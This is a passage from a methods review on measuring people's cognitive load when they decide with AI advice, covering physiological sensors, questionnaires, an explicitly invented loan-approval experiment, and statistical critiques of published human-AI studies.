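*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) used EEG in more natural conditions, recording students in Italy and Denmark while they programmed with and without AI. With AI, the theta/alpha ratio was lower only in the first task, and participants blinked more only in the second. Skin and heart signals did not differ. Burelli and colleagues interpret the ratio and the blinks as signs that people were less mentally engaged when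 the AI wrote the code. That is plausible for the EEG result, but blinking also depends on how much people read, which using an AI changes. The case would be stronger if at least one signal had differed in both tasks.

### Heart rate and its variability

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, which peaks sharply at each beat. The time between peaks gives the heart rate, and the variation in those times is the heart rate variability. Suppose four successive intervals are 800, 850, 780 and 830 milliseconds, though real measurements need far more beats. Their mean is 815 milliseconds, or about 74 beats a minute, and their standard deviation, a common measure of variability, is 31 milliseconds. If the intervals during a harder loan decision are 700, 720, 690 and 710 milliseconds, the heart rate is 85 beats a minute and the standard deviation is 13 milliseconds.

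Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate and make the intervals between beats more regular, because it changes the activity of the nerves that control the heart. Stress and physical activity have the same effects. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* finds that most of the studies it covers use an ECG. It describes a scale from research on industrial workers in which 70 to 100 beats a minute indicates a low workload and more than 175 an extremely high one. Because that scale includes physical work, somebody judging loans at a desk could be thinking as hard as possible and still be rated "low".

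A heart measure usually needs minutes of data. Ekin and colleagues checked the reliability of their signals by splitting each person's trials into random halves and comparing the results. For heart rate variability, reliability was only 0.05 in the easier arithmetic trials, where participants had at most three seconds to answer, so the results from the two halves were almost unrelated. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* nevertheless describes variability as better suited to short, simple tasks such as yes-or-no decisions than to long learning tasks, and best at detecting large differences, such as between mental activity and rest. The two positions are compatible if researchers calculate one score for a block of short loan decisions instead of one for each loan.

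*Estimate the Cognitive Load Using Electrocardiographic Measure* (2025), a video protocol, applies the method to tasks that people do with an AI. It covers preparing participants, attaching the equipment, recording and processing the ECG, and analysing the heart rate data. It compares tasks of different difficulty and reports that people adapt how they make decisions to the difficulty, with corresponding differences in load. The protocol is a useful guide to the procedure, but to find out how much load the AI adds or removes, researchers also have to record people doing the same tasks without the AI.

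When researchers make that comparison, heart signals often show no difference. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found that using the AI assistant Copilot had no significant effect on heart rate, heart rate variability or the skin's electrical activity. The researchers suggest that Copilot left stress unchanged. The heart rate result was close to significance, however (p = 0.074), so a small effect remains possible.

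Heart rate and heart rate variability can also give different results. Saxena and Ganuthula (2025) varied how often 96 students received feedback during arithmetic in *Relationship between feedback frequency and task performance*. The feedback changed the students' heart rate but had no significant effect on its variability. Researchers who record both should decide in advance which one tests their hypothesis.

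### Agreement with questionnaires

Physiological signals and questionnaires agree in some studies and not in others. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (Yim, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reviews several comparisons of EEG and the NASA-TLX questionnaire. During robotic surgery, the two followed the same trend. In a virtual-reality study, making the task harder changed only the questionnaire scores, while changing how people experienced the task changed only the EEG. Other studies found correlations, but at different electrodes and in different rhythms.

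Such scattered correlations can easily arise by chance. In a preliminary study, Yim and colleagues recorded four people doing four memory and arithmetic tasks. For each task, they compared theta power with NASA-TLX scores at 32 electrodes and in two larger regions. They found four perfect correlations and treated them as statistically significant. But two unrelated measures will rank four people in the same order once in 24 comparisons on average, so 136 comparisons would produce five or six perfect correlations by chance.

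In Yim and colleagues' main experiment, people interpreted charts and solved spatial problems, and the EEG estimates again differed from the ratings. Yim and colleagues suggest that EEG may detect effort people are unaware of, but inaccurate EEG estimates would also produce this disagreement.

Two measures can also agree on average but not for individuals. Bend and colleagues had 50 people drive simple and complex routes in a simulator. On the complex routes, fixations were about 12 milliseconds longer on average, and participants rated their workload higher on a questionnaire for drivers. But the people whose fixations lengthened most tended to report smaller increases in workload (a correlation of −0.29), so nobody could have used one measure to estimate the other for a particular driver. Bend and colleagues think the questionnaire captured how crowded the scene was, while fixation length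 captured how hard people were thinking.

Pupils can grow and then shrink as a task gets harder. Bend and colleagues describe two experiments, one using the video game Pong, in which pupils were largest at moderate difficulty and smaller when the task was easy or very hard. In the other experiment, NASA-TLX scores kept rising and performance kept falling as difficulty increased. People may stop trying when a task becomes hopeless, which would explain the smaller pupils on very hard tasks.

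In the loan study, a smaller pupil could mean either that an explanation made the decision easier or that it was so confusing that people gave up. Researchers need at least three levels of difficulty to see such a curve. With only two, they might find no difference in pupil size between an easy application and an impossible one. Effort ratings and accuracy help tell these two cases apart, since someone who has given up will probably make more mistakes and may still rate the application as very demanding.

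We should expect some disagreement between ratings and sensor readings, because people answer a questionnaire from their memory of the whole task, while a sensor records each moment. For a fairer comparison, researchers can collect a rating after each loan and compare it with the signal from that loan. They should also look at changes within each person, since some people have large pupils and some give high ratings whatever the task.

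### When the equipment is worth its cost

Sensors aren't worth using for many questions about AI advice. If researchers only want to know which of two loan screens people find more demanding, a questionnaire is cheaper and easier to interpret. Sensors also reduce the sample. Zhang and colleagues lost 11 of their 45 participants, and Bend and colleagues had usable eye data from only 50 of 105, mainly because their first eye tracker kept failing. Besides buying the equipment, researchers have to calibrate it, clean the data and choose among many possible scores.

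Sensors are most useful when the timing of effort matters. A rating after each loan can't show whether the participant was working hard before the AI's prediction appeared or only afterwards. An eye tracker can help show this if the brightness stays constant, and it also records whether the participant looked at the evidence before accepting the prediction. It is the best choice for most laboratory studies of loan decisions because participants can read and use a mouse normally. EEG suits short, tightly controlled tasks with little movement, and ECG suits comparisons between longer blocks of work.

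Before paying for any of these measures, researchers should run a small test in which the AI panel is present but empty. If adding the empty panel changes the signal as much as moving from an easy loan decision to a hard one, they need to redesign the screen before measuring load.

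## Designing the experiment and interpreting the scores

Suppose researchers want to know whether the bar chart on the loan screen helps people check the AI's predictions. This study and its results are invented, but the study is similar to a real experiment. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight loan applications each. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's prediction, and the rest saw a prediction and one of four types of explanation.

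### The prediction and the conditions

The researchers first write down their predictions, so that they can't count both a rise and a fall in load as success. They think the chart will make the AI's errors easier to spot, so people will work harder when the advice is wrong and follow it less often. They expect effort to change little when the advice is right.

Each participant judges 24 loans in three blocks of eight, with a different screen for each block: no AI, the AI's prediction with a confidence score, or the same plus the bar chart. The order of the blocks is random. Without the no-AI block, the researchers could compare the two AI screens but couldn't tell whether either one saves effort. People may carry over what they learned from the chart to a later block, so the researchers also plan to look at each person's first block on its own. Cau and Spano avoided carry-over by giving each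 person only one condition, but this left about 48 people per condition and meant comparing different people.

In every block, the AI is right about six loans and wrong about two. An even split would yield more data on wrong advice, but the AI would be no better than chance, and participants who noticed would have good reason to ignore it. Cau and Spano told participants that the AI was 83 percent accurate on test data, then showed them loans on which it was right five times out of eight, because they wanted enough errors to study overreliance. Participants had already judged eight practice loans with the same mix and learned the right answers, so some may have stopped believing the 83 percent figure. In the invented study, participants are correctly told that the AI is right 75 percent of the time.

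Right and wrong advice should also be alike in other respects. In Cau and Spano's main session, the AI was right about two of the four loans on which it was highly confident and three of the four on which it wasn't, so it was slightly less accurate when it was highly confident. The invented study gives right and wrong predictions the same average confidence. This makes the score less useful than a real one, but if wrong predictions had lower scores, people might work harder on them for that reason alone. Each block has two wrong predictions, one an approval and the other a rejection. If both were approvals, a participant who rejects nearly everyone would seem good at catching errors.

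### Task complexity as a confound

A decision task can be more complex because the loan is harder to judge or because the screen contains more to read. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 articles on human-AI decisions and found that only a few considered task complexity in their design. Salimzadeh and colleagues measure complexity by counting the pieces of information a person needs, the steps in the task, and any changes in either during the task. Each field on an application counts as one piece of information, as do the AI's prediction and its confidence score. A counterfactual counts as two, because the person has to read which feature would change and what its new value would be. A chart of feature contributions also counts as two.

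By this method, participants without AI had 11 pieces of information to process, one for each field in Cau and Spano's loan application. Those who saw the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy had 14, and those who also saw a chart had 16. The chart group might report more load because there was more on the screen, whatever the chart showed. The researchers can't remove this difference, since the extra information is what they are testing, but they can estimate its effect with the kind of uninformative panel suggested earlier for response times.

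Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Salimzadeh and colleagues found loan-approval tasks of low, medium and high complexity, even though the underlying data were similar. They counted 132 pieces of information in one study that combined loan decisions with predictions of reoffending and plotted relationships between variables. If one team reports that explanations raise load and another reports that they don't, the difference may come from the other information on the screen.

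The count is only a rough guide. It doesn't distinguish a simple table from an elaborate plot, or account for the stakes. It is also a poor measure of how hard a particular loan is to judge, because eight fields that all suggest default make the decision easier than eight that conflict.

Task difficulty can affect cognitive load more than the intervention being studied. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found no significant difference in load between types of forcing function in AI-assisted writing (p = 0.39), but a significant one between writing tasks (p < 0.001). Difficulty can also change the intervention's effect. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), people negotiated with an AI over different numbers of issues, with and without a decision-support display. The effect size for mental demand, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.975 for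 the number of issues and 0.654 for the display. The display's effect also depended on the number of issues, so a study that tested only one number could have made the display look more or less helpful than it is with others.

The invented study deals with this by rotating the loans. The researchers divide the 24 loans into three sets of similar difficulty and show each set equally often with each screen, so a very hard loan affects all three screens equally. Within each set, they also match the loans that the AI gets wrong with those it gets right, using the accuracy and effort ratings of people who judged them without AI. Without this matching, people might put more effort into loans with wrong advice only because those loans are harder.

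In Cau and Spano's study, participants reported less load on the loans where the AI was highly confident, but those loans may have been easier. With only four loans in each group, one or two unusual ones could produce the difference. The effect of confidence did not vary significantly with the type of assistance, as we would expect if the loans themselves were easier, though this doesn't prove that they were. A better check would be to look only at the participants without AI, who never saw the confidence score. If they also reported less load on those loans, the score isn't needed to explain the result.

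### Choosing and timing the measures

Participants give the Paas effort rating after every loan and complete the raw TLX after each block. The effort rating is the main measure because the prediction is about particular loans. The second measure is decision time, which is behavioural rather than self-reported.

Choosing one main measure in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever result looks best. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared TLX ratings from people who solved puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Only time pressure differed significantly (p = 0.048), and no reported pairwise comparison was significant. Testing six independent scales at the 5 percent level gives a 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent, chance of at least one false positive. The TLX scales are correlated, so the true figure is probably lower, but a single result this close to the threshold is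 weak evidence.

Researchers disagree about when to ask participants about cognitive burden. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) asked only after participants had made all their decisions, so that the questions would not influence whether they accepted advice. That concern is reasonable, but one rating at the end can't show whether the burden was greater when the AI gave an answer or when it declined to.

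End ratings also tend to be higher than the average of ratings given after each task, perhaps partly because people mainly remember the hardest tasks. In the first experiment in *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement*, 87 secondary-school students solved three easy and three hard puzzles about days of the week. Ratings on the nine-point scale averaged 3.75 for students who rated each puzzle and 5.23 for those who rated only once, at the end. The second figure is close to the average of 5.47 for the hard puzzles alone. Memory of the hard puzzles can't be the whole explanation, because the end rating was also higher in a later experiment with only hard puzzles (6.00 against 5.46). Students who knew that a rating was coming also gave lower end ratings than those who didn't (4.68 against 5.59).

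In the invented study, participants learn about the ratings beforehand and give one after every loan. Another 36 people give no ratings until the end. If this group follows wrong advice much more often than the others, being asked for ratings repeatedly has probably made the others more careful.

Interpreting the scores depends on the exact scale too. Cau and Spano used the Single Ease Question after each loan, with a scale from 1 for "very easy" to 7 for "very difficult". The standard scale runs in the opposite direction, so a reader who assumed it would get the results backwards.

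Before the main study, 12 people take part in the pilot suggested earlier, with obviously easy and obviously hard loans. The researchers also use it to check for a floor effect, where ratings are so low that they can't fall much further. In *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement*, students who solved only easy puzzles rated their effort at 1.25 on average after each puzzle and 1.14 at the end, on a scale that starts at 1. The two averages didn't differ significantly, but both were so close to the minimum that there was little room for a difference. If many people in the pilot choose 1 or 2 for the ordinary loans, the researchers need harder ones.

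A pilot can also include a rating that the added load should not change. Pilli and Nallur imposed load with a complicated conversation and found no significant difference in physical demand. If physical demand had risen as much as mental demand, participants might just have been rating everything higher.

### Sample size and registration

Cau and Spano calculated their sample size before recruiting. They needed 191 people for their main hypothesis about load and 286 for their most demanding test. Because they were testing five hypotheses with regression models, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which increased the required sample sizes. This is better than choosing a round number, but the calculations assumed medium effects and did not cover the interaction between explanations and correct advice, which they examined later.

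The invented study's main prediction is an interaction. For each participant, the researchers calculate how much the chart changes effort on wrong advice and subtract how much it changes effort on right advice. They decide that a difference of 0.6 points is the smallest that would matter to them. Earlier data suggest that this quantity has a standard deviation of 2.5 across people, so they need

(2.8 × 2.5 / 0.6)² ≈ 136 people.

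The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5 percent significance level, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. They recruit 144 people so that each order of blocks and each pairing of loans with screens occurs equally often. They would need four times as many people to detect an interaction half as large.

They then publicly register the plan, including the prediction, the main measure, the statistical model and the rules for excluding participants. The exclusion rules need particular thought. For example, Cau and Spano analysed only people who passed all five attention checks, which removes careless answers but may also remove some of the people most likely to copy the AI.

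Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they say so. Cau and Spano found that counterfactual explanations were associated with lower load when the advice was correct (p = 0.0009), and they describe this result as post hoc. It is a good hypothesis to test in a new study.

### Analysing repeated ratings

The main results of the invented study are:

| Screen | AI's advice | Correct decisions | Mean effort (1–9) | Average time |
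|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Would have been right | 65% | 5.4 | 24 s |
| No AI | Would have been wrong | 65% | 5.4 | 24 s |
| Prediction | Right | 85% | 4.5 | 20 s |
| Prediction | Wrong | 45% | 5.7 | 27 s |
| Prediction and chart | Right | 95% | 3.8 | 23 s |
| Prediction and chart | Wrong | 25% | 4.2 | 24 s |

The first two rows match, so the loans the AI got wrong were no harder than the others. The chart reduced effort by 0.7 points when the advice was right and by 1.5 when it was wrong. The interaction is therefore −1.5 − (−0.7) = −0.8, the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

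To see how certain this is, they have to allow for each person giving many ratings. Some people rarely go above 4 and others rarely go below 6, so another rating from the same person adds less information than one from someone new. Cau and Spano collected eight load ratings from each of 288 people, or 2,304 in total. If two ratings from the same person correlate at 0.4, each condition's average is as uncertain as it would be if the study had 2,304 / (1 + 7 × 0.4), or about 606, independent ratings in total. An analysis that ignored this would give confidence intervals for differences between groups only about half as wide as they should be.

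A mixed model handles the problem by estimating how people and loans differ. For the two screens with AI, it could be

effort = b₀ + b₁ × chart + b₂ × wrong + b₃ × chart × wrong + person + loan + error

where "chart" and "wrong" are 1 if the screen has a chart or the advice is wrong, and 0 otherwise. In the invented data, b₀ is 4.5, b₁ is −0.7, b₂ is 1.2 and b₃ is −0.8. Adding all four gives 4.2, the effort for wrong advice with a chart. The "person" term allows some people to give higher ratings than others, and the "loan" term allows some loans to take more effort. The researchers also let the chart's effect vary from person to person, which White and colleagues did not do for the chatbot in their programming experiment.

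Generalized estimating equations, an alternative to mixed models, estimate the average effect and adjust its uncertainty for the correlation between ratings from the same person, without estimating how each person differs. Cau and Spano used them for load, and mixed models for accuracy and reliance. Either approach is reasonable with a few hundred participants, but the estimating equations usually group ratings only by person, so they don't account for the possibility that a few unusual loans produced the result.

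Some researchers test the chart's effect separately for right and wrong advice, then claim that the effects differ because only one is significant. *Ride a Crooked Mile* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, shows why this doesn't work. An estimate with a p-value of 0.01 is 2.58 standard errors from zero, and an estimate with a p-value of 0.20 is 1.28 standard errors from zero. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the gap of 1.3 between them has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

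In the invented study, the researchers test b₃ directly and get a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.2 to −0.4, so the chart very probably reduced effort more on loans where the advice was wrong. Accuracy on those loans was also 20 percentage points lower with the chart (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 28). The chart seems to have reassured people instead of helping them find the error.

### When the difference is not significant

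The raw TLX averaged 41 with the prediction alone and 40 with the chart. The difference of −1 isn't statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −3 to 1), but this alone doesn't show that the workload was equal.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) draws that kind of conclusion. It compared the TLX scores of people who received moral advice from humans, from an AI, or from an AI that gave its reasoning. The groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.303), and the paper concludes that load "remained stable". But its statistics imply 83 people, or about 28 in each group. With groups that small, comparing two of them has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since an F statistic of 1.60 would give a p-value of about 0.21, not 0.303.

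An equivalence test is the proper way to support a claim of equal load. The researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, here 3 points, which is the low end of the increases that Kuo and colleagues produced when they deliberately made the email and mystery tasks worse. They then test whether the true difference is greater than −3 and whether it is less than 3. With a standard error of 1, the estimate of −1 is 2 standard errors above the lower limit (p = 0.02) and 4 below the upper one (p < 0.001). Both tests are significant, so the totals are equivalent within 3 points. The 90 percent confidence interval, −2.7 to 0.7, gives the same result because it lies entirely between −3 and 3.

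With 36 participants and the same difference, the standard error would be 2 and the 90 percent interval would run from −4.4 to 2.4, which would be inconclusive. Both studies could truthfully report "no significant difference", but only the larger one would have evidence of equivalence.

Readers can sometimes do a similar calculation themselves. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in load between people with high and low need for cognition, with an estimate of −0.08 and a standard error of 0.12. They label the estimate as log-odds, which doesn't suit a numerical rating. If it is instead in points on their seven-point scale, the 95 percent interval is −0.32 to 0.16. That would rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point, which is more informative than the p-value of 0.47.

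### The efficiency score and how it fails

Paas and Van Merriënboer (1993), in *The Efficiency of Instructional Conditions*, combined performance and effort into one score for comparing ways of teaching. Researchers first convert both to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a result is above or below the average across all conditions. Efficiency is then

E = (z-performance − z-effort) / √2

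On a graph with effort on one axis and performance on the other, E is the perpendicular distance from the line where the two z-scores are equal, which is why the formula divides by √2. If condition A has a performance score of 0.5 and an effort score of 0.3, its efficiency is 0.2 / √2 = 0.14. Condition B, with scores of 0.2 and −0.4, has an efficiency of 0.6 / √2 = 0.42. B counts as more efficient, although people performed worse in it, because they put in much less effort.

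This trade may be acceptable when two lessons both teach the material well enough. It is risky with AI advice, because people can save effort by not checking. In the invented study, accuracy has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points and effort one of 1.6 points, which gives:

| Screen | Correct decisions | Mean effort | z-performance | z-effort | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 5.4 | −0.47 | 0.44 | −0.64 |
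| Prediction | 75% | 4.8 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Prediction and chart | 77.5% | 3.9 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0.57 |

Copying the AI can earn a high efficiency score because the AI is usually right, so the apparent success in the chart could be misleading. A participant who copied every prediction and rated the effort as 1 would get 75 percent of the loans right and score 1.75. A careful participant who got seven out of eight right and rated the effort as 7 would score −0.35.

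Splitting the results by whether the AI's advice was right shows the problem. The copier got all six loans right when the AI was right, and both loans wrong when it was wrong. Likewise, the chart's small advantage in overall accuracy came from the loans where the AI was right. On the loans where the AI was wrong, participants got 25 percent right with the chart, 45 percent with the AI but no chart, and 65 percent without AI.

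An efficiency score can hide extra mistakes even when researchers calculate it only for loans with wrong advice. If the standard deviations are 40 percentage points for accuracy and 2 points for effort, no AI scores 0.25, the prediction alone −0.21 and the chart −0.04. The chart now scores below no AI but still above the prediction alone, because low effort makes up for the extra mistakes. Researchers should therefore report accuracy and effort separately for right and wrong advice, and an efficiency score only in addition. In *Conceptions Of Efficiency*, Hoffman and Schraw (2010) compare three ways of calculating efficiency and also recommend using several measures in the same study.

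### When measures disagree

The invented study's measures seem to contradict one another. With the chart, reported effort fell by 0.9 points, but the average decision took over a second longer, and the TLX total hardly changed. The researchers should first ask what else affects each measure, rather than pick the result they like or average the three into one index.

Decision time includes reading the chart, which could explain why decisions became slower while effort fell. A better comparison is between right and wrong advice on the same screen. With the prediction alone, participants took 7 seconds longer and rated their effort 1.2 points higher when the AI was wrong. With the chart, the differences were 1 second and 0.4 points. So although the chart increased time and reduced effort overall, people reacted less to the AI's errors on both measures. Together, these results are stronger evidence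 of reduced checking than either measure alone.

The TLX total hardly changed because the separate ratings nearly cancelled out. Mental demand fell by 9 points and effort by 6, while frustration rose by 7 and time pressure by 2, perhaps because the chart's labels were hard to read.

When no such explanation is available, the researchers should judge the prediction by the registered main measure and word their conclusion in terms of what it measured. "The chart lowered reported effort" is a safer claim than "the chart lowered cognitive load". They can test an explanation in a second study, for example by using an eye tracker to see whether people look at the application before accepting the advice.

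Agreement between measures also needs careful interpretation. Pilli and Nallur found that people who recalled more of the conversation also reported higher mental demand, and took this as support for the questionnaire. The correlation was only 0.13, so one measure accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. The positive direction is also hard to interpret, because overloaded people should have remembered less. People who tried harder may have both remembered more and found the task more demanding.

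### A reporting checklist

Babaei and colleagues' checklist covers the details of a workload questionnaire. For an experiment on AI advice, a reviewer can also ask:

- Did the researchers say in advance whether they expected load to rise or fall, and which result would count as success?
- Did people judge the same cases without AI?
- How often was the advice right, and did that match what participants were told about the AI?
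- Were the cases with wrong advice as hard as those with right advice, and did each case appear with every version of the screen?
- How much information did each screen contain, and how many decisions did each person make?
- Which load measure was the main one, and which way did its scale run?
- When did participants rate their load, and did they know beforehand that they would have to?
- Did a pilot show that the measure could tell easy cases from hard ones, with room for scores to fall?
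- What size of effect did the researchers plan for, and did the calculation cover the interaction with advice correctness?
- Which analyses and exclusions did they register, and which did they add later?
- Did the statistical model allow for repeated ratings from the same person and for differences between cases?
- Did they test the interaction directly and report it with a confidence interval?
- If they claim that load was equal, what margin did they set, and did an equivalence test support the claim?
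- Did they report accuracy and load separately for right and wrong advice?
- Did they report every load measure they collected, including any that disagreed with the main one?
- Can other researchers get the cases, data and analysis code?

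## What load measurements show about AI advice and explanations

In the invented study, a bar chart made loan decisions feel easier even when the AI was wrong. Cau and Spano's real loan experiment suggests that a high confidence score may do the same.

### Confidence scores

The 288 online participants were in six groups: one without AI, one that saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four that also saw one type of explanation each (feature weights, similar cases, a rule or counterfactuals). The study measured cognitive load only with the Single Ease Question, on which a higher rating meant that participants found the loan more difficult.

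When the AI's confidence was high, the odds that participants agreed with it were about 3.4 times as large as when it was low. Participants also rated the high-confidence loans as less difficult (coefficient −0.41, standard error 0.06). The coefficient is almost certainly in rating-scale points, because the ratings averaged about 3.3 for these loans and 3.7 for the others.

The results for each loan tell us more than the coefficient. The percentages match the 240 participants who had AI.

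| AI's advice | AI's confidence | Followed the advice | Decided correctly | Mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 90% | 90% | 3.1 |
| Right | High | 85% | 85% | 3.3 |
| Right | Low | 71% | 71% | 3.8 |
| Right | Low | 56% | 56% | 3.7 |
| Right | Low | 44% | 44% | 3.8 |
| Wrong | Low | 72% | 28% | 3.5 |
| Wrong | High | 73% | 27% | 3.4 |
| Wrong | High | 85% | 15% | 3.3 |

The AI was highly confident about the loans in the second and last rows, and 85 percent of participants followed its advice both times. Both loans had an average difficulty of 3.3, but the advice was right for one and wrong for the other. Across all eight loans, participants rated those with wrong advice slightly easier (3.4) than those with right advice (3.5). A bank that used such ratings to choose which decisions to review would miss most of the errors.

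Cau and Spano predicted that low AI confidence would make people reason for themselves and so raise their load. The ratings fit that prediction, but the high-confidence loans may have been easier to judge, or a high score may make a loan feel easier without changing how much people think about it. The Single Ease Question can't distinguish these explanations because it is about the difficulty of the task, not the effort people put in. A participant who studied the applicant's income and one who looked only at the "85 percent" confidence score could both truthfully answer 3.

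The low scores may also have been confusing. They ranged from 9 to 43 percent, because Cau and Spano calculated confidence from the model's uncertainty instead of using the chance that the prediction was right. When there are only two possible answers and one has a 9 percent chance of being right, the other has a 91 percent chance. Participants who took the score literally would have wondered why the AI was recommending the less likely answer. If so, the low scores added load and the high scores didn't remove any. The study can't show whether this happened, because nobody saw a prediction without a score.

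*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 healthcare professionals, reports that high AI confidence scores increased trust and led to overreliance, which reduced diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made people take longer, but the extra time could reflect either careful checking or confusion.

A better test would assign the confidence score at random. Researchers could show the same loan with a score of 60 percent to half the participants and 90 percent to the rest, then ask separately about difficulty and effort. If the higher score reduced only the difficulty ratings, it would be making loans feel easier to judge without reducing the effort of judging them.

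### Types of explanation

Cau and Spano also compared the explanations in unplanned tests. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature weights, but the researchers conclude that counterfactuals lowered load when the AI was right, based on a coefficient of −0.48 with a standard error of 0.14.

That coefficient is an interaction, so it would be −0.48 if counterfactuals lowered difficulty ratings by 0.48 points when the AI was right and had no effect when it was wrong. It would also be −0.48 if they had no effect when the AI was right and raised the ratings by 0.48 points when it was wrong.

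The accuracy results give some support to the second possibility. In the accuracy model, counterfactuals have a coefficient of 0.87, and their interaction with right advice has a coefficient of −0.84. If the model uses wrong advice as its reference category, as the wording suggests, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). Perhaps people worked harder on the wrong predictions and caught more of them.

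The screen layout alone probably doesn't explain the result. The similar cases looked almost the same as the counterfactuals, with three rows of applicants and the differing values highlighted, but they had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or load.

Herm's earlier study, *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (2023), found larger differences between explanations. Among 271 prospective physicians working on a COVID-19 task, the type of explanation strongly affected load, performance and time. Local explanations, which concern a single prediction instead of the whole model, scored best on mental efficiency. All four of Cau and Spano's explanations were local, which may be one reason they differed less. Herm's ranking doesn't show that local explanations help people catch errors, because people can also score well on efficiency by copying an AI that is usually right.

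In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) studied the load of reading an explanation. They used generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. On the loan screen, one curve might show how the predicted risk of default changes with income. A curve with several bends can make the model more accurate but is harder to read than a straight line.

Abdul and colleagues estimated the load by counting the visual chunks in each chart, the pieces a reader has to take in separately, and calibrating the count against reading times. Their method then replaces some curves with straight lines and smooths others. NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* describes a controlled study that compared the method with a simple straight-line model and a model that kept all its curves. The study tested how easily people could read the explanations, remember them and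 apply them to new cases, and found that the method reduced load.

The chunk count is useful because designers can apply it before recruiting participants. But it measures only the chart, and a participant who ignores the chart experiences none of that load. *Incremental XAI* (2024) adds that the method improves one explanation at a time, without accounting for what people learn from earlier ones. By the tenth loan, a participant may know the income curve by heart and need little effort to follow its extra bends.

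A more recent comparison found no clear difference between formats. In their master's thesis, *Effects of Cognitive Load in Human-AI Requirements Engineering*, Praveen and Sasvihalli (2025) asked 61 people who work in or study software engineering to sort ten planned features by priority. Participants did this without AI and then with AI advice that came with a bar chart, text or a confidence score. On a seven-point scale, average effort with AI ranged across the three formats from 4.32 to 4.53 in one pair of tasks and from 4.00 to 4.37 in the other. With about 20 people per format, even a difference of 0.8 points could be due to chance.

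Praveen and Sasvihalli conclude that task complexity consistently influenced load, but their averages don't support this. Without AI, people rated their effort at 4.79 on average when they had two criteria to weigh and 4.77 when they had four. Effort was significantly lower with AI in only one of the two comparisons, and practice could explain that drop because the AI task always came second.

### Evidence instead of recommendations

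Some researchers have tried to make people think by withholding the recommendation. In Tim Miller's "evaluative AI" proposal, the system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to draw the conclusion. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of this idea with 375 participants in Germany. Participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, given 20 characteristics such as age, education and health. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus.

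Kornowicz expected the highest load among people who had to click a button to see the evidence, because they had an extra decision to make. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX once, after the last estimate. The table converts the scores to a 100-point scale.

| What participants saw | People | Mean NASA-TLX | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 26.4 | 41 s |
| Recommendation | 77 | 27.5 | 41 s |
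| Evidence | 64 | 29.2 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 27.0 | 57 s |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 28.0 | 52 s |

Neither load nor the accuracy of the estimates differed significantly between groups, but all three groups with access to evidence took significantly longer than the two without it. Kornowicz contrasts this with Herm's finding that load rose with task time, and suggests that about 15 extra seconds on each of four estimates were too few to affect load.

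People may also have read the evidence instead of studying the 20 characteristics, which could have kept their total load about the same. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, while the groups with AI averaged between 1.6 and 2.0. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because people with AI could also mention the AI, so they had less reason to list characteristics.

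Of the 91 people in the group with evidence on request, 57 opened the evidence for every estimate, while the others skipped some or all of it. The group's average load therefore doesn't measure how demanding the evidence was for people who read it. Comparing readers with non-readers wouldn't isolate that demand either, because people chose whether to open the evidence.

### Cognitive forcing functions

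Forcing functions are meant to raise mental effort, so they are a good test of whether load ratings can detect an increase. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. Participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour.

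Two of the designs showed the suggestions immediately. Each of the three forcing functions required one step before people saw the suggestions, which was answering first, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking. Each participant tried two designs and, after each, rated their agreement with "I found this task difficult" from 1 to 5. Participants also answered a similar question about whether the system was complex.

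| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Task difficulty (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| System complexity (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

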